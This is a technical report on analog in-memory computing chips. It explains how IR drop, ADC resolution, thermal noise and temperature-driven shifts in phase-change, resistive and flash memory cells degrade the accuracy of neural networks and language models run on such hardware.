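Designers often prepare a network for analog hardware by adding random noise to its weights during training, so that it learns to work with imperfect weights. Luquin and colleagues tested whether this also protects against IR drop. They trained two transformers, BERT and ALBERT, to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, adding simple Gaussian noise (independent random errors with a bell-curve distribution) to the weights. They then ran both in simulation with wire resistances from zero to ten times the design value.

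The training helped against ADC rounding and read noise but much less against IR drop. As the resistance rose, accuracy fell quickly toward 50%, the same as guessing, and ALBERT's dropped noticeably even at modest resistance. The results differ because Gaussian noise shifts each weight independently, so much of it cancels along a column, while IR drop weakens many products at once, by an amount that depends on all the active inputs.

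The usual calibration, with one scale and one offset for each column, helped both networks tolerate much more IR drop. It corrects only the average loss, so the part that varies with the input remains.

Luquin and colleagues did not include IR drop in training, because their circuit model made even ordinary inference about ten times slower. Their study therefore did not test whether training can prepare a network for IR drop. IR drop is worse in designs with thinner wires, higher conductances or longer columns.

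### Amplifier gain and offset

An amplifier at the end of each column is meant to hold the wire at a constant voltage while the current flows, and further circuits copy the current into the ADC. In the design of Luquin and colleagues, the amplifier's voltage shifts by a few millivolts depending on the current. The cells operate at 200 mV, so a 2 mV shift changes their currents by 1%.

The transistors in these circuits also differ slightly from column to column. One column might multiply everything by 1.03 and add a small constant, while its neighbor multiplies by 0.98. The same calibration corrects these gains and offsets, although both shift as the chip warms. A gain that changes with the size of the signal is harder to correct. Luquin and colleagues saw large errors at small currents, where some of the ADC's transistors were almost switched off. Adding a small constant current kept those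 transistors working properly but used some extra energy.

Simulations do not always model such errors correctly. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) points out that a real chip keeps its own pattern of errors from one calculation to the next, and uses a simulator that reproduces this. If a simulator draws new errors for every multiplication, they partly average out over many tokens, but the fixed errors on a real chip would not. Calibration also has no fixed pattern to correct in such a simulator.

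### The range and resolution of the ADC

An ADC with b bits divides its range into 2^b steps and rounds the signal to the nearest one. The rounding error has a standard deviation of Δ/√12, where Δ is the step size, or about 0.29 of a step. The error is systematic because the same signal always rounds the same way. But a tiny change in the signal can change the error completely, so no fixed correction removes it, and engineers usually treat it as random noise.

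The ADC's steps are coarse compared with the signal because its range has to include sums that almost never occur. Suppose a column adds 512 products that lie between −1 and 1 and have a typical size of 0.1. The sum could be anywhere from −512 to 512, but it is typically about √512 × 0.1 = 2.3 because products with opposite signs partly cancel. A 9-bit ADC that covers the full range has steps of 2, so most results fall within a step or two of zero. With 12 bits, the steps are 0.25. The possible range grows in proportion to the number of rows, while the typical signal grows only with the square root of that number.

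A designer can narrow the ADC's range so that typical signals fill more of it, but then the ADC clips the largest sums, and electronic noise becomes larger relative to the smaller steps. Karfakis and Gupta add that many chips use one range for a whole array, because circuits for a separate range in each column can take up about as much area as the ADC. If a few columns have large outputs, the shared range has to be wide, which makes the steps coarse for all the other columns.

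The way an ADC measures the signal can also add error. The design of Luquin and colleagues, like the IBM and Micron chip, counts how often the current fills a small capacitor. Any charge left over after the last full count is missed, an error of up to one count. To save energy, they also tried replacing the 127-nanosecond pulse with two short ones, 15 nanoseconds for the upper four bits of the input and 7 for the lower three. Each count in the first pulse is worth eight, so the missed charge can be worth up to eight counts. The error at the ADC's output was 2.62 times as large as with the long pulse. Shortening the single pulse to 22 nanoseconds instead made the error about 7 times as large.

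### Thermal noise

Heat keeps the electrons in every conductor in random motion, so the current fluctuates even when there is no voltage. The standard deviation of this thermal noise is

√(4kTG × B)

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, G is the conductance and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the circuit measures. A faster read needs more bandwidth and therefore picks up more noise.

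The column of 512 cells above has a total conductance of 2.56 mS. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) and a bandwidth of 10 MHz, its noise is

√(4 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.00256 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ A

or about 20 nA, against a full-scale current of 256 µA. One step of an 8-bit ADC over that range is 1 µA, 50 times the noise. The read noise of the cells themselves is usually larger. If each cell's current fluctuates by 1%, independently of the others, the column's current fluctuates by about 113 nA.

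Thermal noise also affects the voltage on a capacitor. When a switch connects a capacitor to a circuit and then opens, the capacitor keeps whatever voltage the noise had at that moment. The standard deviation is

√(kT/C)

where C is the capacitance. The resistance of the switch does not appear, because a higher resistance makes more noise but also narrows the bandwidth, and the two effects cancel. A capacitor of 10 femtofarads (fF) at 300 kelvin has a noise of about 0.64 mV. A 1 fF capacitor has about 2 mV and a 100 fF capacitor about 0.2 mV.

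Thermal noise is random and hardly depends on the input. It grows with the square root of the absolute temperature, much more slowly than some other effects of heat on a chip.

### Adding charge instead of current

Some designers avoid many of these problems by storing the weights in SRAM and adding charge on capacitors. SRAM holds each bit of a weight as a 0 or a 1, so it has no programming error, read noise or drift. Each cell multiplies its bit by the input and puts the result on a metal capacitor as charge. The circuit then connects all the capacitors on a column, and the charge spreads evenly among them, making the final voltage proportional to the sum of the products. Once the charge has settled, no current flows, so the resistance of the wire no longer affects the result. Chip factories can also make metal capacitors that match very closely.

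Connecting many capacitors together also reduces the thermal noise. If a column has 512 capacitors of 1 fF each, they act as one capacitor of 512 fF, with a noise of about 0.09 mV. For a 9-bit ADC that covers 0.8 V, this is about 0.06 of a step.

In *IMC-CLINIC*, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University and EnCharge AI, which develops chips of this kind, argue that the ADC's resolution, rather than noise in the array, is then the main limit on accuracy. They cite measurements of earlier chips that closely matched an exact digital simulation. Their own tests on language models were simulations of LLaMA-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion weights, using 8-bit inputs and weights. The simulated arrays split each number into two 4-bit halves and multiply the halves separately. The four results are then multiplied by 256, 16, 16 and 1 and added digitally. A rounding error in the product of the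 two upper halves therefore counts 256 times as much as one in the product of the two lower halves.

The table gives the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for different ADCs and array sizes. The original model's perplexity is 7.81. The last column shows the results when Chen and colleagues also clipped the largest inputs and weights, typically to 50–70% of their original range, so that the remaining values filled more of the ADC's steps.

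| ADC bits | Rows per array | Perplexity | Perplexity with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 29,718 | 42.63 |
| 9 | 512 | 175.70 | 12.27 |
| 10 | 512 | 10.25 | 9.04 |
| 9 | 128 | 10.36 | 9.04 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 4,409 | 19.35 |
| 9 | 2,048 | 19,972 | 37.89 |

Without analog noise, the model was useless with 8-bit ADCs and good with 10-bit ones. Using a quarter of the rows helped almost exactly as much as adding a bit. With n rows and b bits, the ADC's step is proportional to n/2^b. A matrix needs a number of tiles proportional to 1/n, and the variances of their rounding errors add, so the total rounding error is proportional to √(1/n) × n/2^b = √n/2^b. Cutting n from 512 to 128 therefore halves the error, as does adding a bit. However, smaller arrays need more conversions, and ADCs with more bits use more energy per conversion.

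*SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) aims to get the benefit of high resolution with less energy by using 12-bit ADCs for the outputs whose errors do the most harm and 9-bit ADCs for the rest. On LLaMA-2-7B, using 12 bits for 80% of the computation gave a perplexity of 5.57, against 5.47 for an 8-bit digital version. In the paper's energy model, the weight matrices ran about seven times as efficiently as on digital hardware. A lower-energy setting with far fewer 12-bit ADCs gave a perplexity of 7.01.

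To test the effect of noise, the researchers used this setting and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.4 of an ADC step before each conversion. The table also gives the model's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. The digital version scored 66.6%, and guessing would score about 36%.

| Added noise (ADC steps) | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
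|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.01 | 59.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.31 | 58.3% |
| 0.2 | 8.47 | 54.3% |
| 0.3 | 12.50 | 47.5% |
| 0.4 | 43.79 | 38.4% |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 of an ADC step hardly mattered, because rounding alone has a standard deviation of 0.29 of a step and the two combined come to 0.31. When the noise rose to 0.4 of a step, the combined figure was 0.49, which is like losing about three-quarters of a bit, and the model did little better than guessing. The claim that the ADC is the main limit therefore holds only if the noise stays well below a fifth of a step.

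That is harder with finer ADCs, because their steps are smaller while the noise stays the same. The 0.09 mV in the example above is 0.06 of a 9-bit step but almost half of a 12-bit step. The noise levels in the tests were also assumed, not measured on a chip. Chen and colleagues did not test ADCs above 10 bits in *IMC-CLINIC*, partly because the smaller steps make those ADCs more sensitive to noise.

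### The cost in storage density

Because SRAM cells are large, these arrays can hold only a small part of a language model at a time. The simulated accelerator in *SMART-AIMC* has 128 arrays, each with 512 rows and 256 columns of single bits. One array holds 16,384 weights of 8 bits each, and the whole accelerator holds about 2.1 million, less than a tenth of the 24 million on the IBM and Micron flash chip. To run LLaMA-2-7B once, the accelerator would have to refill all its arrays more than 3,000 times.

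How much this matters depends on how often the chip uses each weight before replacing it. The energy estimate in *SMART-AIMC* assumes a prompt of 2,048 tokens, so the chip uses each loaded weight in 2,048 multiplications. When the model writes its answer one token at a time for a single user, the chip may use each loaded weight only once. In *IMC-CLINIC*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that moving weights can reduce the savings in this phase, and expect serving many users at once to help.

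Reloading also makes calibration harder. Each array holds many different tiles in turn, so designers typically calibrate once for a whole weight matrix, according to Karfakis and Gupta. In their simulations of SRAM arrays with 4-bit and 6-bit ADCs, neural networks that worked with separate settings for each tile could collapse in accuracy when all the tiles shared the same settings.

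## How heat changes the stored weights

An SRAM cell stores a bit, so heating the chip doesn't change its weights. Phase-change, resistive and flash cells store analog values, and heat changes those values in three ways. A cell's conductance shifts as soon as its temperature changes, and shifts back when the cell cools. Drift and relaxation are faster in a warm cell, and cooling doesn't reverse them. If the cell gets hot enough or stays warm long enough, it loses its stored value, and the chip has to write it again.

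A chip can estimate the immediate shift from one reading of its own temperature, but drift and loss of the stored value depend on how hot the cell has been since the chip last wrote to it.

### The immediate shift in phase-change cells

In amorphous phase-change material, most electrons need some extra energy before they can carry current, and heat supplies it. The conductance follows the Arrhenius law:

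G = G* × exp(−Ea/kT)

Here Ea is the activation energy, the extra energy an electron needs, in electronvolts (eV). T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin), and G* is a constant for each cell. Dividing the law at one temperature by the law at another removes G*:

G(T2) / G(T1) = exp[(Ea/k) × (1/T1 − 1/T2)]

Heating from 25 °C (298 K) to 100 °C (373 K) multiplies conductance by exp(7.82 × Ea), where Ea is the activation energy in electronvolts. Syed and colleagues measured an activation energy of 0.29 eV in a film about 5 nanometers thick of amorphous GST, the most common phase-change alloy, so its conductance rises by a factor of exp(0.29 × 7.82) ≈ 9.7. The carbon liner in their cells has an activation energy of 0.10 eV, so its conductance rises by a factor of exp(0.10 × 7.82) ≈ 2.2. Warming the amorphous film from 25 to 35 °C raises its conductance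 by about 44%.

A single number can't fully correct the shift because activation energy differs from cell to cell. In *Temperature Compensation Schemes for In-Memory Computing using Phase-Change Memory*, Giannopoulos, Le Gallo and colleagues simulated an array of 256 × 256 cells in which the activation energy of the amorphous material had a mean of 0.20 eV and a standard deviation of 0.015 eV. The table gives the conductance at several temperatures, relative to its value at 25 °C, and the error that remains after the chip corrects for the average shift, for a cell whose activation energy is one standard deviation above the mean.

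| Temperature | Ea = 0.10 eV | Ea = 0.20 eV | Ea = 0.29 eV | Error left by a 0.015 eV spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3% |
| 55 °C | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 70 °C | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 8% |
| 85 °C | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 10% |
| 100 °C | 2.2 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 12% |

At 100 °C, the average amorphous cell conducts 4.8 times as well as at 25 °C. A cell with an activation energy of 0.215 eV conducts 5.4 times as well, so its reading is still about 12% too high after the chip divides by 4.8 to correct for the average rise. The average rise affects all cells, so the errors it causes add up along a column, while the differences between cells are independent and partly cancel.

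### Why the shift depends on the weight

Those figures are for amorphous material alone, and most cells also contain crystalline material, which responds much less to heat. In *Cryogenic In-Memory Computing with Phase-Change Memory*, Lombardo, Gautam and colleagues (2025) measured GST cells from 5 to 400 kelvin (−268 to 127 °C). Before studying the immediate shift, they warmed the cells to 42 °C overnight and then left them for 30 days so that drift during the measurement would not distort the result.

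The resistance of fully crystalline cells changed nearly linearly with temperature, from about 2,000 ohms at 300 kelvin to only about 5,000 ohms at 5 kelvin. The resistance of fully amorphous cells rose from about 5 million ohms to around 10 trillion ohms over the same range. It followed the Arrhenius law down to about 180 kelvin and changed less steeply below that. In partly crystalline cells, the effective activation energy rose with resistance, so the high-resistance cells that store small weights shift by larger factors than the low-resistance cells that store large ones.

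In a simple model, the current crosses a crystalline part and then an amorphous part, so their resistances add. The crystalline part has a fixed resistance of 40 kilohms, which limits the total conductance to 25 µS. The amorphous part has an activation energy of 0.20 eV, so its resistance falls by a factor of 4.8 between 25 °C and 100 °C.

| Weight | Conductance at 25 °C | Amorphous resistance at 25 °C | Amorphous resistance at 100 °C | Conductance at 100 °C | Weight read at 100 °C |
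|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25 µS | 0 | 0 | 25 µS | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 µS | 40 kΩ | 8.4 kΩ | 20.7 µS | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 5 µS | 160 kΩ | 33.5 kΩ | 13.6 µS | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 µS | 760 kΩ | 159 kΩ | 5.0 µS | 0.20 |

The largest weight stays the same, and the smallest becomes four times too large. The example in the first section used weights of 0.5 and −0.2. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, the output should be 0.4, but at 100 °C it is about 0.56. With the inputs swapped, it should be 0.05 but is about −0.13. No single scale factor can correct both outputs, because one of them has the wrong sign.

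This model leaves out much of a real cell's geometry, and networks can tolerate some of the error. The experiments in *Temperature sensitivity of analog in-memory computing using phase-change memory* covered 10,000 cells of doped GST and networks with more than 1.1 million weights. In these experiments, one scale factor per array prevented any significant loss of accuracy.

### What a projection liner changes

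In a projected cell, the liner lies alongside the amorphous material and carries most of the current that would otherwise have to pass through it. When two conductors share a current, each affects the total in proportion to its share. If a fraction f of the current passes through the amorphous material, the effective activation energy of the pair is

Ea(effective) = f × Ea(amorphous) + (1 − f) × Ea(liner)

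Syed and colleagues measured activation energies of 0.29 eV for the amorphous material and 0.10 eV for the liner. With these values, a cell has an activation energy of 0.119 eV if the amorphous material carries 10% of the current, and 0.102 eV if it carries 1%. They then measured 27 cells in the amorphous state at different temperatures, and the average activation energy was close to the liner's 0.10 eV. The same weighting by current applies to drift. The circuit models in *Design of projected phase-change memory mushroom cells for low-resistance drift* give a drift coefficient proportional to the share of the current that passes through the drifting material.

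A liner with an activation energy of 0.10 eV still conducts 2.2 times as well at 100 °C as at 25 °C. In the simple model above, the weights of 0.5 and 0.2 would become 0.69 and 0.35 instead of 0.83 and 0.54, which is closer to the correct values but still far off. Much of the improvement comes from a more uniform shift, which now depends on the liner, which is similar in every cell, and much less on the amorphous region, which differs from cell to cell.

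The liner material also makes a big difference. Giannopoulos and colleagues modeled a liner, typically a metal nitride, whose conductance changes by about 0.3% per degree and rises by about 27% between 30 and 100 °C. With this liner, the two weights in the simple model would become 0.56 and 0.24.

The simulation started with a liner 500 times as conductive as the amorphous material at 30 °C. Heating to 100 °C makes the amorphous material 4.2 times as conductive and the liner 1.27 times as conductive, so the ratio falls to about 150. The amorphous material then carries 0.7% of the current instead of 0.2%. An 11% difference between cells in that share changes the total current by less than 0.1%.

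The liner narrows the range of conductances available for storing weights. With a liner 2 nanometers thick, the models in *Design of projected phase-change memory mushroom cells for low-resistance drift* gave a ratio of 14 between the highest and lowest resistance, compared with about 2,500 at 300 kelvin in the cells that Lombardo and colleagues measured. Neural networks with tens of millions of weights were still more accurate with the liner in *Optimization of projected phase change memory*.

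### Faster drift and partial crystallization

The immediate shift raises the conductance of an amorphous cell, while drift lowers it. Lombardo and colleagues wrote cells to many states at each temperature and followed their resistance over time. The drift coefficient in the table is the exponent in the drift law. It is positive when the conductance falls and negative when it rises.

| Temperature | Cells affected | Change over time |
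|---|---|---|
| Below about 110 K (−163 °C) | Cells with amorphous material | Conductance moves up and down at random |
| From about 130 K (−143 °C) upward | Mainly fully amorphous cells | Conductance falls, with a drift coefficient of about 0.12 |
| Above about 350 K (77 °C) | Mainly cells in intermediate states | Conductance rises because part of the amorphous material crystallizes |

The drift coefficient of a fully amorphous cell is roughly the same over a wide range of temperatures, which might suggest that heat makes no difference to drift. But the drift coefficient describes a cell that stays at one temperature. Lombardo and colleagues explain drift as a slow rise in the activation energy:

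Ea(t) = Ea(t0) + ν × kT × ln(t/t0)

where ν is the drift coefficient. Because the rise is proportional to T, a hot cell moves further than a cool one in the same time. With ν = 0.12, the activation energy rises by 0.028 eV between 1 second and 10,000 seconds (about three hours) at 25 °C, and by 0.036 eV at 100 °C. If the hot cell then cools to 25 °C, it has 25% of its original conductance. A cell that stayed at 25 °C has 33%, so the heated cell ends up about a quarter lower.

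Giannopoulos and colleagues wrote a small matrix into projected cells, varied the temperature between 25 and 55 °C, and calculated 5,000 multiplications from the currents they measured. Some results were inaccurate because a few cells conducted less than expected from temperature alone. The researchers concluded that the heat had sped up relaxation in these cells.

Drift also makes a cell more sensitive to temperature. If the activation energy has risen by 0.028 eV, warming from 25 to 100 °C multiplies the conductance by a factor 25% larger than in a freshly written cell. A correction based on measurements of new cells would therefore be wrong for old ones.

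Partial crystallization makes the errors harder to correct because it raises conductance instead of lowering it. In an array at 100 °C, fully amorphous cells may be losing conductance while cells in intermediate states gain it. A common scale factor can correct a fall or a rise shared by all the cells, but not a mix of the two. Cooling doesn't reverse the crystallization, because the material has to be melted by a new write pulse to become amorphous again.

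Cooling below room temperature doesn't always reduce the error. Lombardo and colleagues used their measurements to simulate a 256 × 256 matrix over a year, without correcting for drift. The error was larger at 200 kelvin and 100 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, because the cells still drifted and also fluctuated more. Near 5 kelvin, the cells almost stopped drifting but fluctuated strongly, and the error was similar to that at room temperature.

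### Alloys for warmer chips

Changing the alloy can make both drift and crystallization less harmful. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *State-Independent Low Resistance Drift SiSbTe Phase Change Memory*, made cells from an alloy of silicon, antimony and tellurium and measured a drift coefficient of about 0.04 at 65 °C across the whole range of conductances. At that rate, a cell loses about a third of its conductance between 25 seconds and a week after writing. Because all cells lose about the same fraction, a single scale factor can restore most of the weights.

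Cheng and colleagues then simulated the transformer BERT with these cells, and it lost less than 2% of its accuracy over more than seven days at 65 °C. The cells also passed a retention test of 48 hours at 85 °C. Drift and retention both depend on how much of a dopant, an added element, the alloy contains, so they had to find an amount that was acceptable for both. Their drift figure is for one temperature, so it does not show how the cells behave when the chip warms and cools.

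Alloys with extra germanium crystallize at higher temperatures, which makes them a common choice for hot environments such as cars, but their crystalline state can be unstable. Ciocchini, Palumbo and colleagues found that both the amorphous and the crystalline state drift and decay in germanium-rich GST. They attribute the change in the crystalline state to relaxation at the boundaries between crystal grains and to grain growth. Even the largest weights in such cells can therefore change over time, so they can't serve as a fixed reference.

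Careful circuit design can keep much of this from affecting the output. In *A 28-nm FD-SOI CMOS Analog-IMC Core Based on PCM*, Zurla, Vignali and colleagues (2026) built a chip with 4 million germanium-rich cells and designed it to resist drift and changes in temperature. Its multiplication error stayed below 2.14% from −40 to 125 °C. The test chip in *An embedded PCM Peripheral Unit adding Analog MAC In-Memory Computing Feature* also corrects for drift, and it lost less than 1% of its accuracy in 24 hours at 85 °C.

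### The immediate shift in resistive memory

In resistive memory, heat can lower large weights and raise small ones. A cell in its high-conductance state has an unbroken filament of oxygen vacancies, which conducts somewhat like a metal. Heat barely changes the number of electrons that carry current, but it makes the atoms vibrate more, which scatters the electrons and lowers the conductance. In the low-conductance state, the filament has a gap, and electrons need extra energy to hop across it. Heat supplies that energy and so raises the conductance, as it does in amorphous phase-change material.

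Koh, Dananjaya and colleagues (2026), in *Operando thermal behaviour of transistor-integrated memristors*, measured how heat changes conductance in five cells, each with a tantalum-oxide layer 3 nanometers thick and its own transistor. They stepped each cell through 128 conductance levels at temperatures from 25 °C to 150 °C. With heating, the highest levels fell, the lowest rose, and levels around the 40th hardly changed. The ratio of the highest to the lowest conductance fell from about 17 at 25 °C to about 5 at 150 °C. The full range returned when the cells cooled.

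Koh and colleagues also wrote cells at room temperature and heated them only for reading, and the conductance changed in the same way. This shows that the shift comes from reading a warm cell and does not require a change in what the cell stores. The transistor's current also fell with heat. This added to the loss in the high-conductance state but had little effect in the low-conductance state, where the memory cell limits the current.

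The effect on a weight depends on how the design represents it. Suppose that warming the chip to 150 °C lowers a 170 µS cell to 130 µS and raises a 10 µS cell to 26 µS, which narrows the ratio from 17 to 5. If the levels in between shift along a straight line, then

G(hot) = 0.65 × G(cold) + 19.5 µS

Heat multiplies each cell's conductance by 0.65 and adds 19.5 µS, so a pair of cells at 90 and 10 µS moves to 78 and 26 µS. The difference, which represents the weight, falls from 80 to 52 µS. The added 19.5 µS cancels in the subtraction, so every weight stored in a pair shrinks by the same factor. In a design with one cell per weight and a fixed offset, the 19.5 µS remains as an error, and a weight of zero no longer reads as zero.

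Real cells don't follow a straight line exactly. After Koh and colleagues applied a straight-line correction fitted to their data, the conductances still differed from the room-temperature values by about 8.6 µS on average. Without the correction, their simulated image classifiers, with weights trained in software, lost up to 2.7% of their accuracy on handwritten digits and up to 4% on pictures of clothing, compared with classifiers using ideal cells.

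Heat may not affect the high- and low-conductance states equally. *RL Guided Thermal Aware Quantization for Efficient and Robust ReRAM CIM Systems* describes resistive cells whose high conductance drops quickly above about 330 kelvin (57 °C), while the low conductance rises slowly. In such cells, most of the error would come from the large weights.

### How resistive cells lose their values

Permanent changes in conductance involve moving atoms, which takes much more energy than moving electrons. The time a cell takes to change by a given amount also follows an Arrhenius law, t = t* × exp(Ea/kT), but with a far higher activation energy. This lets engineers test ten years of storage in a few hours or days. They bake chips at several high temperatures, measure how much faster the cells change at each one, calculate the activation energy from the differences, and extrapolate to lower temperatures.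 In *Data Retention Investigation in Al:HfO2-based RRAM Arrays* (2018), for example, Perez, Mahadevaiah and colleagues baked cells for 10 hours at 190, 210 and 230 °C.

Kopperberg, Wouters and colleagues (2024) ran the largest such test in this report, described in *Accurate evaluation method for HRS retention of VCM ReRAM*. They used five chips, each with 5.6 million resistive cells, and wrote half of the cells to a high-conductance state and half to a low one. They baked each chip at a different temperature between 125 and 250 °C and let it cool before each reading, so that only lasting changes showed up.

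After 30 hours at 150 °C, the high-conductance cells had lost only a little of their current. Some low-conductance cells conducted more than before and others less, so their distribution widened as well as shifted. Kopperberg and colleagues could not derive a reliable activation energy from the distribution's average, but they derived one of about 2 eV from its width. Their simulations suggest that the cells diverge because vacancies spread sideways out of the filament in some, which lowers the current, and jump into the gap in others, which raises it.

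With an activation energy of 2 eV, the process runs about 670 times faster at 125 °C than at 85 °C, so a change that takes a day at 125 °C would take almost two years at 85 °C. This suits memory for ordinary data, which typically has to retain it for 5 to 10 years at 85 to 125 °C and only needs the two states to remain distinguishable.

An analog weight has to stay close to one value, often an intermediate level, and intermediate levels are less stable than the extremes. Shim, Meng and colleagues, in *Impact of Multilevel Retention Characteristics on RRAM based DNN Inference Engine*, wrote hafnium-oxide cells to four levels and measured them for up to 80,000 seconds (about 22 hours) at 25, 55, 85 and 120 °C. The average conductance fell fastest in the two middle levels. In the lower one, the differences between cells also grew much faster at high temperatures. The researchers think the filaments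 in these intermediate states are weak and so change shape more easily.

They then simulated an 18-layer image classifier, using two cells for each 4-bit weight. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 55 °C and above, even when they included only the fall in average conductance. The simulation did not correct for this shared loss, so the result is pessimistic for a chip that does. Networks with 1-bit weights, which use only the lowest and highest levels, tolerated heat better but started from a lower accuracy.

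Baroni, Glukhov and colleagues (2022), in *Low Conductance State Drift Characterization and Mitigation in Resistive Switching Memories*, found that a cell's state before writing also affects how its conductance drifts. Their cells had conductance levels 25 µS apart. The standard method starts every cell at 25 µS and raises the conductance to the target. For the four levels from 50 to 125 µS, they used an alternative that starts at 200 µS and lowers it. They kept arrays at 25, 55, 85 and 125 °C for a week.

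Cells tended to return to the state they were in before the last write. At 125 °C, the median conductance of cells written from below fell by as much as two levels, or 50 µS. The median of cells written from above hardly moved, although some of these cells drifted upward. Writing from above also kept cells with the same target closer together at up to 85 °C, but this advantage was no longer clear at 125 °C. In a simulated digit-recognition network, accuracy was up to almost 40% higher with cells written from above.

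### Resistive cells without a filament

Some resistive cells have no filament and switch by moving oxygen across their whole area. This makes switching smoother and more uniform, but earlier cells of this type usually lost their values within minutes to hours. Lee, Ievlev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Long Retention in Area-Dependent Resistive Memory with Phase-Separated Amorphous Tantalum Oxide*, made such a cell with a switching layer 15 nanometers thick. They set four cells to 1, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.2 µS and kept them at 190 °C for 22 hours. All four changed by less than 10%. They attribute this to the tantalum oxide separating into oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor regions that are stable next to each other, so the oxygen has no tendency to spread out evenly.

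Lee and colleagues expect the cells to keep their values for ten years at 85 °C because filament cells with similar results at 190 °C do. This extrapolation depends on the activation energy, which they could not calculate because no cell failed during the test. For 22 hours at 190 °C to represent ten years at 85 °C, the activation energy must be at least about 1.13 eV. At 0.7 eV, the same test would represent only about five months at 85 °C.

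A change of just under 10% would also be harmless for widely spaced digital levels but large for an analog weight. The cells are still far from a practical array. They were 20 to 60 micrometers wide, the test pulses lasted half a millisecond or more, and some cells began to fail after about 9,000 write cycles.

### Flash

A flash cell stores its weight as charge, and heat can change the current without changing the charge. Analog designs often read flash cells below their threshold voltage, where the current is small and depends exponentially on the voltage:

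I = I0 × exp[(V − Vth) / (n × kT/q)]

Here V is the read voltage, Vth is the threshold voltage, q is the charge of an electron, and n is a number, usually between 1 and 2, that depends on the transistor. The voltage kT/q rises from 25.7 mV at 25 °C to 32.2 mV at 100 °C. The threshold voltage also falls as the cell warms, typically by around a millivolt per degree.

For example, two cells with n = 1.5 might have threshold voltages 100 and 200 mV above the read voltage. Warming them from 25 to 100 °C lowers both thresholds by 75 mV. If I0 stays the same, the first cell's current rises about 8-fold and the second's about 13-fold. The ratio between the currents, which represents the ratio between the weights, falls from 13 to 8. As in phase-change memory, the smaller weights grow by the larger factor, so one scale factor for the whole array can't correct them all.

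Heat also helps electrons escape from the floating gate, which changes the threshold voltage permanently. Brazzini and colleagues saw their cells drift noticeably over 60 days, but they kept the cells at room temperature, so their data don't show how much heat speeds up the loss. If the activation energy were 1 eV, the cells would change about 35 times as fast at 55 °C as at 25 °C, and the 60-day change would take less than two days.

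## How heat changes the circuits, and why a chip heats unevenly

Heat also changes the transistors, amplifiers and converters around the memory cells. Most of these changes are systematic. Many papers blame the accuracy loss of hot analog chips on "thermal noise", which confuses these changes with random noise.

### Why thermal noise is not the main problem

Thermal noise, meaning the random motion of electrons, grows only with the square root of the absolute temperature. Warming a chip from 25 °C (298 K) to 100 °C (373 K) increases it by 12% (√(373/298) = 1.12). Running the circuit ten times faster, with ten times the bandwidth, multiplies it by 3.2.

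Simulations fit this pattern. *Thermal Heating in ReRAM Crossbar Arrays* (Smagulova, Fouda and Eltawil, 2023), a review of work on resistive memory, cites an image classifier that scored 88.2% at 300 K and 88.1% at 400 K when the arrays ran at 100 MHz. At 1 GHz, it scored 83.5% at 300 K and 80.5% at 400 K. The review also describes a design whose accuracy fell from 61.7% to 23.4% when its rows warmed from 340 to 360 K. Thermal noise rises by only 3% over that range, so something else must have caused the loss.

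Some papers use the term for every change that temperature makes to a cell. *ThRIve* (Sharma, Dhingra and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the exponential rise in the conductance of resistive and phase-change cells, but then models this as a Gaussian error with an average of zero. Training a network with such errors may prepare it for differences between cells, but not for the rise in conductance that the cells share.

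*HeTraX* (Dhingra, Doppa and Pande, 2024) uses the true thermal-noise formula for a simulated transformer accelerator. It reports no loss of accuracy with the resistive memory at 57 °C and a loss of up to 3.3% at 78 °C. Under that formula, noise rises by only about 3% between those temperatures. For a 25 µS cell read at 0.1 V with a bandwidth of 10 MHz, the noise is about 0.02 µS at both temperatures, less than a thousandth of the conductance. With values like these, the formula can't explain the reported loss.

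### What heat does to a transistor

Heat lowers a transistor's threshold voltage, which raises the current, but it also lowers the mobility of the electrons (how easily they move through the transistor), which reduces the current. *Loss Measurement of Low RDS Devices Through Thermal Modelling* (2023), a paper on power transistors, explains that the two effects cancel at one gate voltage. Below that voltage the current rises with temperature, and above it the current falls.

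A transistor might have a threshold of 0.45 V at 25 °C that falls by 1 mV per degree, and a mobility that drops by a typical 29% between 25 and 100 °C. Once the transistor is on, its current is roughly proportional to the mobility times the square of the gate voltage above threshold.

| Gate voltage | Effect of the lower threshold | Effect of the lower mobility | Current at 100 °C, relative to 25 °C |
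|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 V | × 2.25 | × 0.71 | 1.61 |
| 0.86 V | × 1.40 | × 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1.20 V | × 1.21 | × 0.71 | 0.86 |

A designer can make a circuit more stable by choosing a gate voltage near the canceling point. Many analog designs instead run their transistors below threshold, where they use much less power but the current depends exponentially on temperature. *TReCiM* (2025) uses ferroelectric transistors, which store a weight in the polarization of a layer in the gate. It reads them at only 0.35 V, which saves power but makes them more vulnerable to heat. In a similar cell, *Low Power and Temperature-Resilient Compute-In-Memory Based on Subthreshold-FeFET* (2023) found that the current varied by up to 52.1% between 0 and 85 °C when the transistor ran below threshold, compared with 20.6% when it was fully on.

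Leakage, the small current through a transistor that is switched off, rises for the same reason. Talukder, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Temperature Dependent Characteristics and Electrostatic Threshold Voltage Tuning of Accumulated Body MOSFETs*, measured a transistor 27 nanometers wide whose threshold fell steadily from 0.61 V at 100 K to 0.42 V at 400 K, so it was about 0.48 V at 300 K. Changing the current tenfold took 90 mV of gate voltage at 300 K and 115 mV at 400 K. With the gate at zero, the current is therefore about 5.4 factors of ten below its threshold value at 300 K but only 3.7 at 400 K, which makes leakage about 50 times larger at 400 K.

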